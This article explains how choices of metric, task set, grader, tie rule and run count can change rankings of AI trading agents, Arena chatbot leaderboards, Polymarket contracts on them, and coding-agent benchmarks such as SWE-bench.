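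The agents decided on every fifth trading day, so the check can detect a leak that lasts one evening only if a cut falls on one of those days. None of the three cuts in 2026 did. If cuts are placed at random, the chance that all three miss is $(4/5)^3$, or about 51%. When Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks, though it still can't detect what a model remembers from training.

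### Alpha and exposure

An agent can make money by choosing good stocks, or by holding almost any stocks while the market rises. To separate these, Wang fits an equation to each run's daily returns:

$$r_t - r_t^{f} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{market}_t + \beta_2\,\text{size}_t + \beta_3\,\text{growth}_t + \beta_4\,\text{momentum}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's return on day $t$ and $r_t^{f}$ is the return on short-term government debt. The four factors are the returns of the market relative to $r_t^{f}$, small companies relative to large ones, growth stocks relative to the market, and recent winners relative to recent losers. Each exposure, $\beta$, measures how strongly the account moved with that factor. Alpha, $\alpha$, is the average return that the exposures do not explain, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the day's remaining noise.

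None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the standard error of alpha over one year is about 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would need an alpha of roughly 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents are unlikely to have had much skill on average. In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return.

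Individual decisions looked no better. Wang compared them with the same trades in random stocks from the same sector on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill. Removing the headlines changed returns by −0.3 points on average (interval −3.4 to +2.7).

"Alpha" has a simpler meaning in some benchmarks. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) defines it as the agent's return minus that of a buy-and-hold strategy. In 2022, Claude Haiku 5.5 made four trading decisions in its blind run and returned 1.4% while SPY lost 18.6%. By the simple definition, its alpha against SPY would be 20 percentage points, but its four-factor alpha was zero. The 20 points would matter to someone who wanted to avoid losses that year, but they are no evidence that the model can pick stocks.

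### Ranking models on one run

Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. That is more than half the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models of 2026.

In one blind run of 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna returned 1.5%, which would have placed it fifth of six against the other models' averages. A rerun with the same seed returned 16.1%, enough for first place and well above SPY. Wang had made small changes to the code between the two runs, but the task and the model were the same.

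By a rough calculation, a model that is truly 8.7 points better than another will come out ahead about 91% of the time when each is run once. This assumes that differences between runs follow a bell curve with the same spread for every model. If the model is only one point better, it will come out ahead 56% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take more than 100 runs per model. One run per model might separate the best from the worst, but it can't order the models in between. Even the 8.7-point gap is uncertain, because the top model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had only one blind run in 2026.

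A few repeats may still not be enough. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) averaged three runs per model, and its seven highest-ranked models returned between 1.9% and 2.5%. It reports a standard deviation of 1.7 points for one of them, Kimi-K2, so that model's three-run average has a standard error of about one point. This is larger than the 0.6-point gap between the highest and lowest of the seven returns, so the models are effectively tied on return alone.

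### Correcting an error or choosing a measure

In Alpha Arena, DeepSeek had the higher peak and Qwen3 Max had the higher final balance, and both facts are true whichever one decides the contest. The headline rule's 32.0 basis points, however, are a profit that no trader could have made, so the corrected result should replace them.

The close-to-close number measures how far prices moved in the direction of the news, which is a reasonable test of whether a rule or a model reads headlines correctly. But it is a mistake to call that movement a trading profit. A trader with a fast news feed might capture part of it by buying in after-hours trading at 16:06, but would pay the 16:06 price rather than the closing price. Wang found no measurable profit left an hour after a headline, and the data on faster trades cover only a few weeks.

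In Cai and colleagues' tests, five models built portfolios from the same 2026 market data. When each model chose stocks once and held them for two months, GPT-5 had the highest return. When the models could trade every day, GPT-5 came last and Claude Opus 4.7 came first. An investor could follow either schedule, so both rankings are usable, and neither is a correction of the other. Some of the difference may be due to changed behavior, since the models made new decisions under daily trading, or to luck, since each had only one daily run.

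### What live contests can and cannot settle

A live contest prevents look-ahead through either the news feed or the model's training data, because tomorrow's headlines haven't been written yet. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran 21 models for 50 days on live prices and news. An organizer can also give each model several accounts at once to measure how much its results vary by chance.

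But those 50 days happened only once, so a model released later can't trade them live, and nobody can rerun them without headlines to see whether the news helped. Parallel accounts also share the same market, so they can't show how a model would do in a crash that didn't occur.

Backtests on recent months are a compromise. *STOCKBENCH* uses March to June 2025, after the training cutoffs of the models it tested, and other researchers can repeat it. But newer models' training data can cover the test period. Claude Haiku 5.5's training data run to June 2026, so it may already have memorized about half of the newest period in Wang's benchmark. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) avoids the problem of news timestamps by giving its agents only prices and indicators derived from them, but it can't test whether they use news well.

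## Betting markets on which company has the best AI model

Besides its contracts on Alpha Arena, Polymarket runs monthly contracts on which company has the best AI model. They pay out according to Arena, a website (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Trading on the contract for the end of February 2026 reached $22.5 million, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February?*

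### How Arena turns votes into scores

A user types a prompt, reads two answers, and picks one or calls it a tie. Ranking models by their share of wins would favor those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that takes the strength of each opponent into account. Every model $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$, and its chance of beating model $j$ is

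$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Two equally strong models each win half the time. A lead of 0.5 gives the stronger one 62% of the votes.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena estimates the strengths. Let $Y_n$ be 1 if the left-hand model won vote $n$ and 0 if the right-hand one did, and let $p_n$ be the chance of a left-hand win under the formula above. Arena looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, which means maximizing

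$$\sum_n \big[\,Y_n \log p_n + (1 - Y_n)\log(1 - p_n)\,\big].$$

Ties need an extra rule. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined a version in which Arena counted each decisive vote twice and each tie as one win and one loss. Arena then multiplied the models' estimated strengths by 400 and added a constant, which changes the scores but not the ranking. On the published scale, a model with a ten-point lead wins only about 51% of the votes between the two.

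### Style control

Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. To separate this preference from the quality of the content, Li and colleagues added four terms to the formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

Here $z_1$ measures how much longer $i$'s answer is than $j$'s, and the other three compare the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Arena estimates the weights $\gamma$ and the strengths from the same votes. Length mattered most. $z_1$ is based on the difference in length divided by the total length, so an answer of 40 tokens (word pieces) against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02.

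Suppose model B beats model A in 52% of votes but its answers are always twice as long, so $z_1$ is 1/3 in B's favor. If $\gamma_1$ is 0.6, length adds 0.2 to B's log-odds of winning. A 52% win rate corresponds to total log-odds of 0.08, so B's own strength must be 0.12 below A's. Turning on style control therefore moves the lead from B to A.

When LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, introduced the adjustment in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Both tables used the same votes, so these are reversals in the strict sense.

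Both tables are legitimate. With style control off, the score measures which model's answers people prefer as written. With it on, the score estimates which they would prefer if both models wrote in the same style. That estimate may be wrong because length and quality can have a common cause. Li and colleagues give the example of working through a problem step by step, which may make an answer both longer and better. Adjusting for length could then remove credit the model deserves.

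### Polymarket's rules, clause by clause

Polymarket has rewritten its rules several times. The August 2025 version below comes from Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the June 2026 version from Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, and the August 2026 version from Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August*.

| | August 2025 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
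|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding number | Arena score | Rank | Rank |
| Style control | Off | Off | Off |
| First tie rule | Alphabetical order of companies | Unrounded score | Unrounded score |
| Second tie rule | None | Alphabetical order | Alphabetical order |
| Check time | Noon, New York time, on the last day of the month | Same | Same |
| If Arena disappears for good | Another source decides | Another source decides | "Other" wins |

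Arena's text leaderboard has style control on by default, but Polymarket's main contracts use the table with style control off, which visitors have to select. Polymarket also runs smaller contracts on the default table. In November 2025, contracts with "best AI model" in the title used the table with style control off, and those with "top AI model" used the default. But in August 2025, the individual contracts in the "best" group used the word "top" even though they were based on the table with style control off, so traders had to read the rules to know which table counted.

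The 2025 rules didn't address rounding, so a narrow lead could become a tie in a table of whole numbers, as in the invented case of Alpha and Beta. The 2026 rules prevent this by using unrounded scores.

An exact tie still goes to the company whose name, as written in the contract, comes first alphabetically, so Anthropic would beat Google. If Polymarket listed Google as Alphabet, its parent company, Google would win the same tie.

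The check time can matter because Arena sometimes adds strong models on the last day of a month. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, joined the text leaderboard on July 31, 2026. It had been on Arena's leaderboard for agents since July 13, but the contracts count only the text leaderboard. The changelog gives dates without hours, so it doesn't show whether a model arrived before or after noon. A similar question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open has a check time of about 5 p.m., so a new leader that appeared at 2 p.m. would count there but not on Polymarket.

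Arena also changes its method while contracts are open. The style-control-on contract for June 2026 opened on October 10, 2025, according to Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons between two models. The prompts in these chats were longer and harder on average. Arena also found that voters in these chats favored the left-hand answer, and that models had an advantage when an earlier reply in the chat came from the same company. It added a term to the formula for each bias, and over the next month it added similar votes from March through May. Someone who bought a contract in October was therefore betting partly on methods Arena hadn't chosen yet.

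### August 2025

The clearest sign that the style setting can matter comes from August 2025, when GPT-5 was released. Arena added the model to its text leaderboard on August 7. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reported that the version with high reasoning took first place in every category. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, described its lead over Google's Gemini as slight.

On Polymarket, though, Google was the favorite. A commenter on a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed this to Gemini 2.5 Pro already having the higher score with style control off, an explanation the commenter got from GPT-5. Google's contract paid out at the end of the month and OpenAI's expired worthless, as Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows. One account on the losing side held 1,342 "Yes" shares bought at 52 cents each.

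The style setting probably reversed the order of the two models in mid-August. It's less certain that the setting decided the contract, because that depends on whether GPT-5 still led the default table at noon on August 31. GPT-5's lead there was small and was gone by the end of September, when Google won Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, which had style control on.

### Contracts that differ only in style control

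A better test is to compare two contracts with the same check time, one with style control off and one with it on. For November 2025, these were Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* and Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?* For December, the comparison is between PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* and Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* The second contract for February 2026 was Accrue's *Which company has the #1 AI model end of February?*

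| | Main contract | Trading volume | Style control on | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google | $7.5 million | Google | $0.9 million |
| December 2025 | Google, at 99.9% | $31.1 million | Google | $2.4 million |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | Anthropic | $0.9 million |

The two versions agreed in all three months. The main December entry is a price recorded while trading was still open, but an upset at that price would have been very surprising.

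Three months are too few to estimate how often the setting matters, and they may not be typical. In each month, one company held the top two places in at least one of the tables. Swapping those two models would have changed which model ranked first, but not which company won.

### First on the date, or first at any time before it

All these contracts resolve based on a single check of the leaderboard. A contract could instead depend on whether a company's model has the highest score at any point up to a certain date. This resembles judging Alpha Arena by peak value instead of final value.

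A contract that paid if a company held first place at any time in August 2025 would have paid for both Google and OpenAI on the default table, because Gemini led until GPT-5 arrived and took first place. If only the ranking at noon on August 31 counted, at most one of them could win.

The prices therefore mean different things. For any company and any final date $T$,

$$P(\text{first at } T) \le P(\text{first at some time up to } T).$$

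If a contract depends only on which company is first at $T$, the chances of all companies, including unlisted ones, add up to 100%. Under the any-time rule, they add up to the expected number of companies that will hold first place at some point, which can be well above one. Google could therefore have a 100% chance and OpenAI a 60% chance under the any-time rule, but not in a contract that depends only on $T$.

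An any-time rule also gives more weight to unreliable early scores. Suppose a new model is really five points weaker than the leader, and its first score has a standard error of six points. Even if the leader's score is exact, the new model has about a 20% chance of appearing in first place. Each further update while it has few votes gives it another chance. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release and hasn't yet received enough votes since. Polymarket's monthly rules don't exclude preliminary scores, though a contract could.

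### Tied ranks and rank spreads

Arena publishes an uncertainty interval around each score. It used to rank a model by counting the models whose intervals were entirely above its own and adding one, so several models could share first place. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) uses this older rank, breaking ties by score and then by number of votes.

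Arena now gives every model a unique "raw rank", which follows the scores alone, and reports the uncertainty separately as a "rank spread". If model $M$'s interval runs from $L_M$ to $U_M$, the spread runs from its best rank to its worst:

$$\text{best} = 1 + \#\{j : L_j > U_M\}, \qquad \text{worst} = 1 + \#\{j \neq M : U_j > L_M\}.$$

The symbol # means "the number of models for which this is true". To see how it works, take four models from an example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* and treat them as the whole leaderboard:

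| | Score | Interval | Old rank | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1079.39 | 1072.86 to 1085.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1078.14 | 1071.33 to 1084.94 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1074.48 | 1067.19 to 1081.78 | 1 | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061.26 | 1055.31 to 1067.22 | 3 | 4 | 3 to 4 |

Three models shared first place under the old system, and o3 holds it alone under the new one, although no score or interval has changed. o3 leads ChatGPT-4o by only 1.25 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, that lead has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the probability that o3 is the stronger model is only about 60%.

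DeepSeek R1's worst rank is 4 because the top of Gemini 2.5 Flash's interval is 0.03 points above the bottom of DeepSeek R1's. Rounding both bounds to 1067 would change that worst rank to 3.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads (the ranges of ranks they could hold) overlap. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are tied by that definition because both could be third. But o3's entire confidence interval is above Gemini's, so o3 would be ahead under a rule that compared the intervals directly.

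Polymarket's switch from score to rank can't change which model comes first. Under the old ranks, the highest-scoring model was always first or tied for first, because no other model's confidence interval could lie entirely above its own, and it won any tie because ties went to the higher score. The new raw ranks follow the scores directly.

Scores and the old ranks can disagree about second place. Suppose A's interval runs from 1496 to 1504, B has 1490 points with an interval from 1487 to 1493, and C has 1485 points with an interval from 1470 to 1500. B is second by score. Under the old ranks, C shares first place with A because their intervals overlap, and B is behind both because its interval is entirely below A's. C ranks above B because there is less evidence about how good C is, which makes its interval wide enough to overlap with A's.

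### Companies, models and versions

Contracts on the "second best" model can name the company that already has the best one. Google had the best model in November 2025 and also won Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of November?* It won the December version as well (Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December?*). In February 2026, Anthropic won the contract for first place with style control on and also Accrue's *Which company has the #2 AI model end of February?*

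Under the rules, the market resolves to the company that owns the second-ranked model. If the rules instead ranked each company by its best model, the company in first place couldn't also be second, so all three verdicts would have been different. A trader who expected the market to resolve to Google's closest rival would have lost in November even with a perfect forecast of the leaderboard.

The entries that came first and second on the text leaderboard may both be Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with different settings. The model joined on February 6, 2026, and a version that reasons before answering joined three days later as a separate entry.

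In August 2026, traders could bet in separate markets on which company and which model would top the same leaderboard. In mid-August, Anthropic's contract in the company market cost 97 cents, so traders considered the result almost settled. But *Best AI model on August 31*, an unofficial copy of the market on individual models, shows odds of 53% and 45.5% for two effort settings of Claude Opus 5. According to Orrery, one contract in the model market swung between 28 and 87 cents around August 17.

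It also matters whether the leaderboard entry is the model that people can use. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked much lower when Arena tested it. The mistake was to use one system's score as evidence about another. This isn't strictly a reversal, because the two versions behaved differently.

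### Removing two votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete from a historical Arena dataset of 57,477 votes to change which model ranked first. Recalculating the ranking without each possible pair of votes would take far too long, because there are about 1.65 billion pairs. They instead estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the scores exactly.

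Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough to replace GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview in first place. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses are so unlikely under the Bradley-Terry formula that each one lowers a strong model's score a lot.

This is a worst case, because the method looks for the most damaging votes. Removing two votes at random would be very unlikely to have the same effect. The problem also occurs outside AI. In a dataset of 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 was enough to switch the top two teams. On MT-bench, a smaller test with 80 carefully chosen questions and expert judges, switching the top two models required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

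Both GPT-4 models belonged to OpenAI, so the deletion would have reversed the outcome of a contract on individual models but would not have changed who was paid under a contract on companies.

In July 2025, Arena's data cleaning included a filter for repeated prompts that discarded around 10% of all votes. Such a filter is reasonable, but its exact cutoff could decide which of two nearly tied models ranks first.

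Manipulation is another concern when millions of dollars depend on the result. Min and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred fake votes out of 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

### When an unlisted company wins

Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, has a market on which company leads the coding section of LiveBench. This benchmark scores answers against known solutions, so it doesn't use votes or style control. Who gets paid can still depend on which companies Kalshi lists, because if an unlisted company comes first, the contracts on all the listed companies expire worthless.

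Polymarket's monthly markets include an "Other" contract, which pays out if an unlisted company wins. Since August 2026, it also pays out if Arena's leaderboard disappears permanently. Under the earlier rules, Polymarket would have consulted another source, and a listed company could still have won.

If traders think an unlisted company has a 5% chance of winning, the fair prices of Kalshi's contracts on the listed companies add up to about 95 cents. Someone who paid 97 cents for one contract on each, thinking a dollar payout was guaranteed, would be overpaying by about two cents.

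## Which tasks, attempts and graders count on agent leaderboards

Arena's text leaderboard ranks models by people's votes. Most leaderboards for AI agents instead report a success rate, the share of counted tasks that an agent solved. Somebody has to decide which tasks count, how many attempts the agent gets, and who judges whether it succeeded.

### GPT-5 and the 23 missing tasks

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent the code of a real software project and a description of a problem. The agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests that will grade it. The agent solves the task if the tests for the fix pass and the project's older tests still pass. The 500 tasks come from 12 projects.

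OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) scored GPT-5 at 74.9%, just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1 in the same week. But Anthropic counted all 500 tasks, and OpenAI counted 477. It left out the other 23, which it listed by name, because their solutions did not reliably pass on its machines.

Such omissions were common. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 tasks and notes that Anthropic had used only 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks are typically left out because their tests need network access or their old code clashes with the software it depends on. If even a correct patch can fail a task's tests on a given machine, a failure there is not evidence about the model's ability.

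A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means that GPT-5 solved about 357. Its score on all 500 tasks would be 71.4% if it had failed the 23 missing ones, which would put Claude three points ahead, and 76.0% if it had solved them all. Treating 71.4% as the corrected score would assume that a model that solved three quarters of the other tasks can't solve any of these 23.

GPT-5 would need to solve 16 of the 23 missing tasks, or 70%, to stay ahead of Claude. That is slightly below its success rate on the other tasks, so it would keep its lead if the missing ones were of ordinary difficulty. But seven of them come from a single project, the plotting library matplotlib, so their difficulty may not be typical. Epoch AI omitted 16 tasks itself. It found that at least one earlier run had solved 11 of them, and that leaving out the 16 would change GPT-5 mini's score on another leaderboard only from 59.9%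 to 59.8%.

Scoring Claude on the same 477 tasks would be better. Its score on those tasks must be between 73.3% and 78.1%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. Even with both models scored on the same tasks, a lead of 0.4 points is about two tasks, too small to separate them.

The software around a model can matter more than the missing tasks. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5 stressed checking solutions thoroughly. GPT-5 scores 69.0% in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which runs most models through the same simple program. The later GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% with that program and 76.4% with OpenAI's own Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 82.0%, so GPT-5.5 ranks above it with the simple program and below it with Codex. This isn't strictly a reversal, because the scores come from new runs in which the agent behaved differently.

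### Patches that agents never submit

SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) initially reported that GPT-5 solved 23.3% of its 731 public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%, a difference of about four tasks. Agents sometimes stop without submitting a patch, for example when they run out of steps or can't get a tool to work. The benchmark counts these runs as failures. If it left them out, the score would measure how often a submitted patch is right.

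Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 had submitted a patch in 36.9% of its runs and Claude in 74.0%. It is tempting to divide each success rate by these shares, which would put GPT-5 ahead by 63% to 31%. But the shares cover only failed runs, and every solved task also had a submitted patch. If $p$ is the success rate on all tasks and $s$ is the share of failures with a patch, then

$$\text{success among submitted patches} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,s}.$$

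This gives 45% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude, so the near tie still becomes a wide lead. These numbers are rough, because the paper counts 920 failed runs for Claude, more than the 731 public tasks. The shares must therefore include other tasks or repeated runs.

Later runs allow an exact calculation. nilenso's *Reference Tables* counts the submissions in 730 runs per model:

| | Solved | Never submitted | Success on all tasks | Success on submitted tasks |
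|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 319 | 12 | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 265 | 107 | 36.3% | 42.5% |

Claude still leads, but by 1.9 points instead of 7.4. Leaving out unsubmitted tasks helps GPT-5 in both comparisons because GPT-5 failed to submit more often.

OpenAI left out 23 tasks that its machines couldn't grade reliably, whereas here the agent didn't submit a patch. If unsubmitted tasks don't count, an agent can raise its score by giving up whenever it is unsure, and one that submitted only one patch would score 100% if that patch was correct. The success rate among submitted patches is still useful to a programmer who wants to know what share of the patches they review will be wrong.

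The choice of tasks also affects which model leads. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% of 276 private tasks from startups and GPT-5 solved 14.9%, whereas GPT-5 led on the public set. Pooling both sets would put Claude ahead by about four tasks out of 1,007. Each score on the private set has a standard error of about two points, and neither model has a clear lead on either set or on the two combined.

Limits on spending and steps can change the order too. In the first results, GPT-5 was well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 17.6%. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* has later runs with no cost limit and up to 250 steps, in which Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and GPT-5 solved 41.8%. GPT-5 also ran with high reasoning effort this time, so the limits may not explain the whole change. (Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists GPT-5's 36.3% from the previous table as an initial result that might change.)

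Scale Labs ranks models by Arena's old rule, which lets models with overlapping uncertainty intervals share a place. Six models, including Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are tied for fifth, with scores ranging from 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 39.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### One attempt or several

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. If an agent has tried a task $n$ times and succeeded $c$ times, the usual estimate is

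$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all selections of $k$ attempts that contain no success. An agent that succeeds once in four attempts scores 25% on pass@1 and 100% on pass@4.

Suppose a steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others, while an erratic agent has a 40% chance of solving each task.

| | One attempt | At least one success in four | Success in all four |
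|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic agent | 40% | 87% | 3% |

The erratic agent wins only if one success in four attempts is enough. That rule is fair for a programmer who can test four patches and keep the one that works, but poor for customer service, where an agent that cancels the wrong flight can't undo the damage by getting three other attempts right.

Huang, whose two-point margin appeared in the opening section, examined four systems on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Counting success in at least one of four attempts (pass@4), rather than the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1), raised their scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. Someone who compared one company's pass@4 with another's pass@1 could see a large gap between equally good agents. Using pass@4 for all four systems matters much less, because their gains differ by at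 most 2.7 points and only pairs closer than that on pass@1 could change places. None of the six pairs had a clear winner on pass@1.

The run setting and the price of a run also affect the result. In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, the reported success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini ranges from 42.1% to 98.9% across four settings. To include price, Huang subtracts a penalty from each system's success rate:

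$$\text{utility} = \text{success rate} - \lambda \times \text{cost per conversation}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when cost is ignored ($\lambda = 0$). o4-mini overtakes it when $\lambda$ reaches 0.0514 per dollar, where an extra dollar per conversation counts as much as 5.14 percentage points of success. A company's choice between the two should depend on what a failed conversation costs it.

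### Tests, experts and AI judges

Changing the grader can reverse a verdict even when the recorded runs stay the same. Huang reanalyzed 1,302 runs from AgentRewardBench, in which four agents carry out tasks on websites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts labeled the runs, but GPT-4o ranked first when an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, labeled them.

The AI judge passed 18% of the runs the experts had marked as failures and put the overall success rate 7.9 points too high. The benchmark's automatic checks failed 42% of the runs the experts had marked as successes, which made the overall rate 8.6 points too low. Each of these graders reversed the order of one of the six pairs of agents.

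The experts' labels are the better guide to whether an agent did its job, so the AI judge's ranking looks like an error rather than a second legitimate measure. But Claude's lead under the experts' labels is narrow, with a success rate of 33.9% to GPT-4o's 32.8%, so a judge that favors GPT-4o even slightly can reverse the order.

One remedy is to have experts grade some of the runs, then use their grades to estimate how often the automatic grader is wrong and adjust its other scores. After adjustment, the two automatic graders gave average success rates of 27.9% and 27.8%, compared with the experts' 27.8%. Most leaderboards can't do this because they have no expert grades.

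In coding, the people who maintain a project can serve as expert graders. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review patches by agents, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed the tests. A company that plans to use the code probably cares more about whether it is good enough to accept than whether it passes the tests.

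### Huang's rules for declaring a winner

Huang combines these concerns in a procedure for comparing two agents. An analyst first chooses a target, the mix of tasks that the claim is about, along with a grader and a margin. If $\pi_x$ is the weight of task group $x$ in the target and $\hat p_{a,x}$ is agent $a$'s success rate in that group, the agent's score is

$$\hat\psi(a) = \sum_x \pi_x\,\hat p_{a,x}.$$

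The analyst then calculates the difference between the two agents' scores and its uncertainty interval. The comparison gets the first label below that applies:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | An agent has no runs in a task group that the target includes |
| Verifier-sensitive | Experts and an automatic grader pick different winners |
| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the difference is smaller than the margin |
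| Target-sensitive | The target reverses the published order, or clearly moves the difference by more than the margin |
| Stable | None of the above |

On AgentRewardBench, for example, Llama 3.3 has no runs on the group of tasks that involve images, so there is no basis for comparing it with other agents on a set that includes those tasks. Removing them for every agent makes a comparison possible, but only on the remaining tasks.

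Huang tested the labels on simulated agents whose true success rates were known. In each of five scenarios, the procedure assigned the correct label in at least 95.7% of 300 trials.

Huang also measures how much the mix of tasks would have to change before the leader lost its lead. Let $d_x$ be A's lead over B in group $x$, and let $\pi_0$ be the current mix. The sign-flip radius is

$$\rho_0 = \min_{\pi}\ \sum_x |\pi_x - \pi_{0,x}| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_x \pi_x d_x \le 0,$$

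where the weights $\pi_x$ can't be negative and must add up to one. Take a benchmark with 100 tasks from two code repositories:

| | Share of tasks | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| Repository 2 | 20% | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| Whole benchmark | 100% | 64% | 60% | +4 points |

Moving one percentage point of weight from repository 1 to repository 2 reduces A's lead by 0.3 points, so moving 13.3 percentage points erases it. The radius is twice that, about 0.27, because it includes both the weight removed from one repository and the weight added to the other. Giving the repositories equal weight moves 30 percentage points, which puts B ahead by five points. If A led in both repositories, no reweighting could reverse the order, and the radius would be infinite.

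A small radius means the verdict depends heavily on the mix of tasks, but it doesn't show how likely a different mix is. The calculation also assumes the success rates are exact. Repository 2 has only 20 tasks, so B's 20-point lead there is a difference of four tasks and could easily be luck.

### Close pairs in the SWE-bench top ten

When every repository counted equally, 39 of the 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified had no clear winner, which makes them underpowered in Huang's terms. Of the other six, five were stable and one was target-sensitive. Even the stable results are weaker than they look, because if all ten agents were equally good, about two of the 45 separate 95% intervals would still exclude zero on average. With intervals adjusted for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

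Equal weighting changed the score difference by at least two points in 31 of the pairs and by at least five points in seven. One entry that used Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, while an entry from the coding tool TRAE fell from 78.8% to 78.0% and moved ahead of it. But their uncertainty intervals run from 69.0% to 83.3% and from 69.4% to 84.6%, so the data don't show which is better under equal weighting.

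Huang's main finding is that close comparisons are more often unresolved than reversed. If two entries swap places after reweighting, the original winner wasn't necessarily wrong, because there may have been no clear winner under either weighting. The 39-to-1 split is partly due to the order of the labels. A pair can be called target-sensitive only if it isn't underpowered, so some of the 39 underpowered pairs may also depend on the mix of tasks. Comparing only the top ten also selects for entries with similar scores.

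Other leaderboards separate agents better. On DataAgentBench, which tests agents on questions about data, only 10 of 28 pairs of agents were underpowered. On the Open Agent Leaderboard, all 66 pairs among the top 12 were stable. However, that site publishes only totals for each benchmark, so Huang couldn't estimate the uncertainty from individual tasks.

### Arena's new bash score

In October 2026, Arena simultaneously changed the denominator and the grader of one score on Agent Arena, its leaderboard that follows agents as they work for real users. The score concerns bash, a program for running typed commands. The original measure, "bash recovery", counted how many more commands an agent needed after an error before one ran successfully. On October 12, Arena replaced it with "bash reliability", the number of failures per command.

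The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two agents even if neither behaves differently. Suppose a careful agent and a careless agent each run 100 commands. The careful agent makes two errors and needs three further commands to recover from each. The careless agent makes 20 errors but always recovers with its next command. The careless agent ranks first on commands needed to recover (one against three), while the careful agent ranks first on failure rate (2% against 20%).

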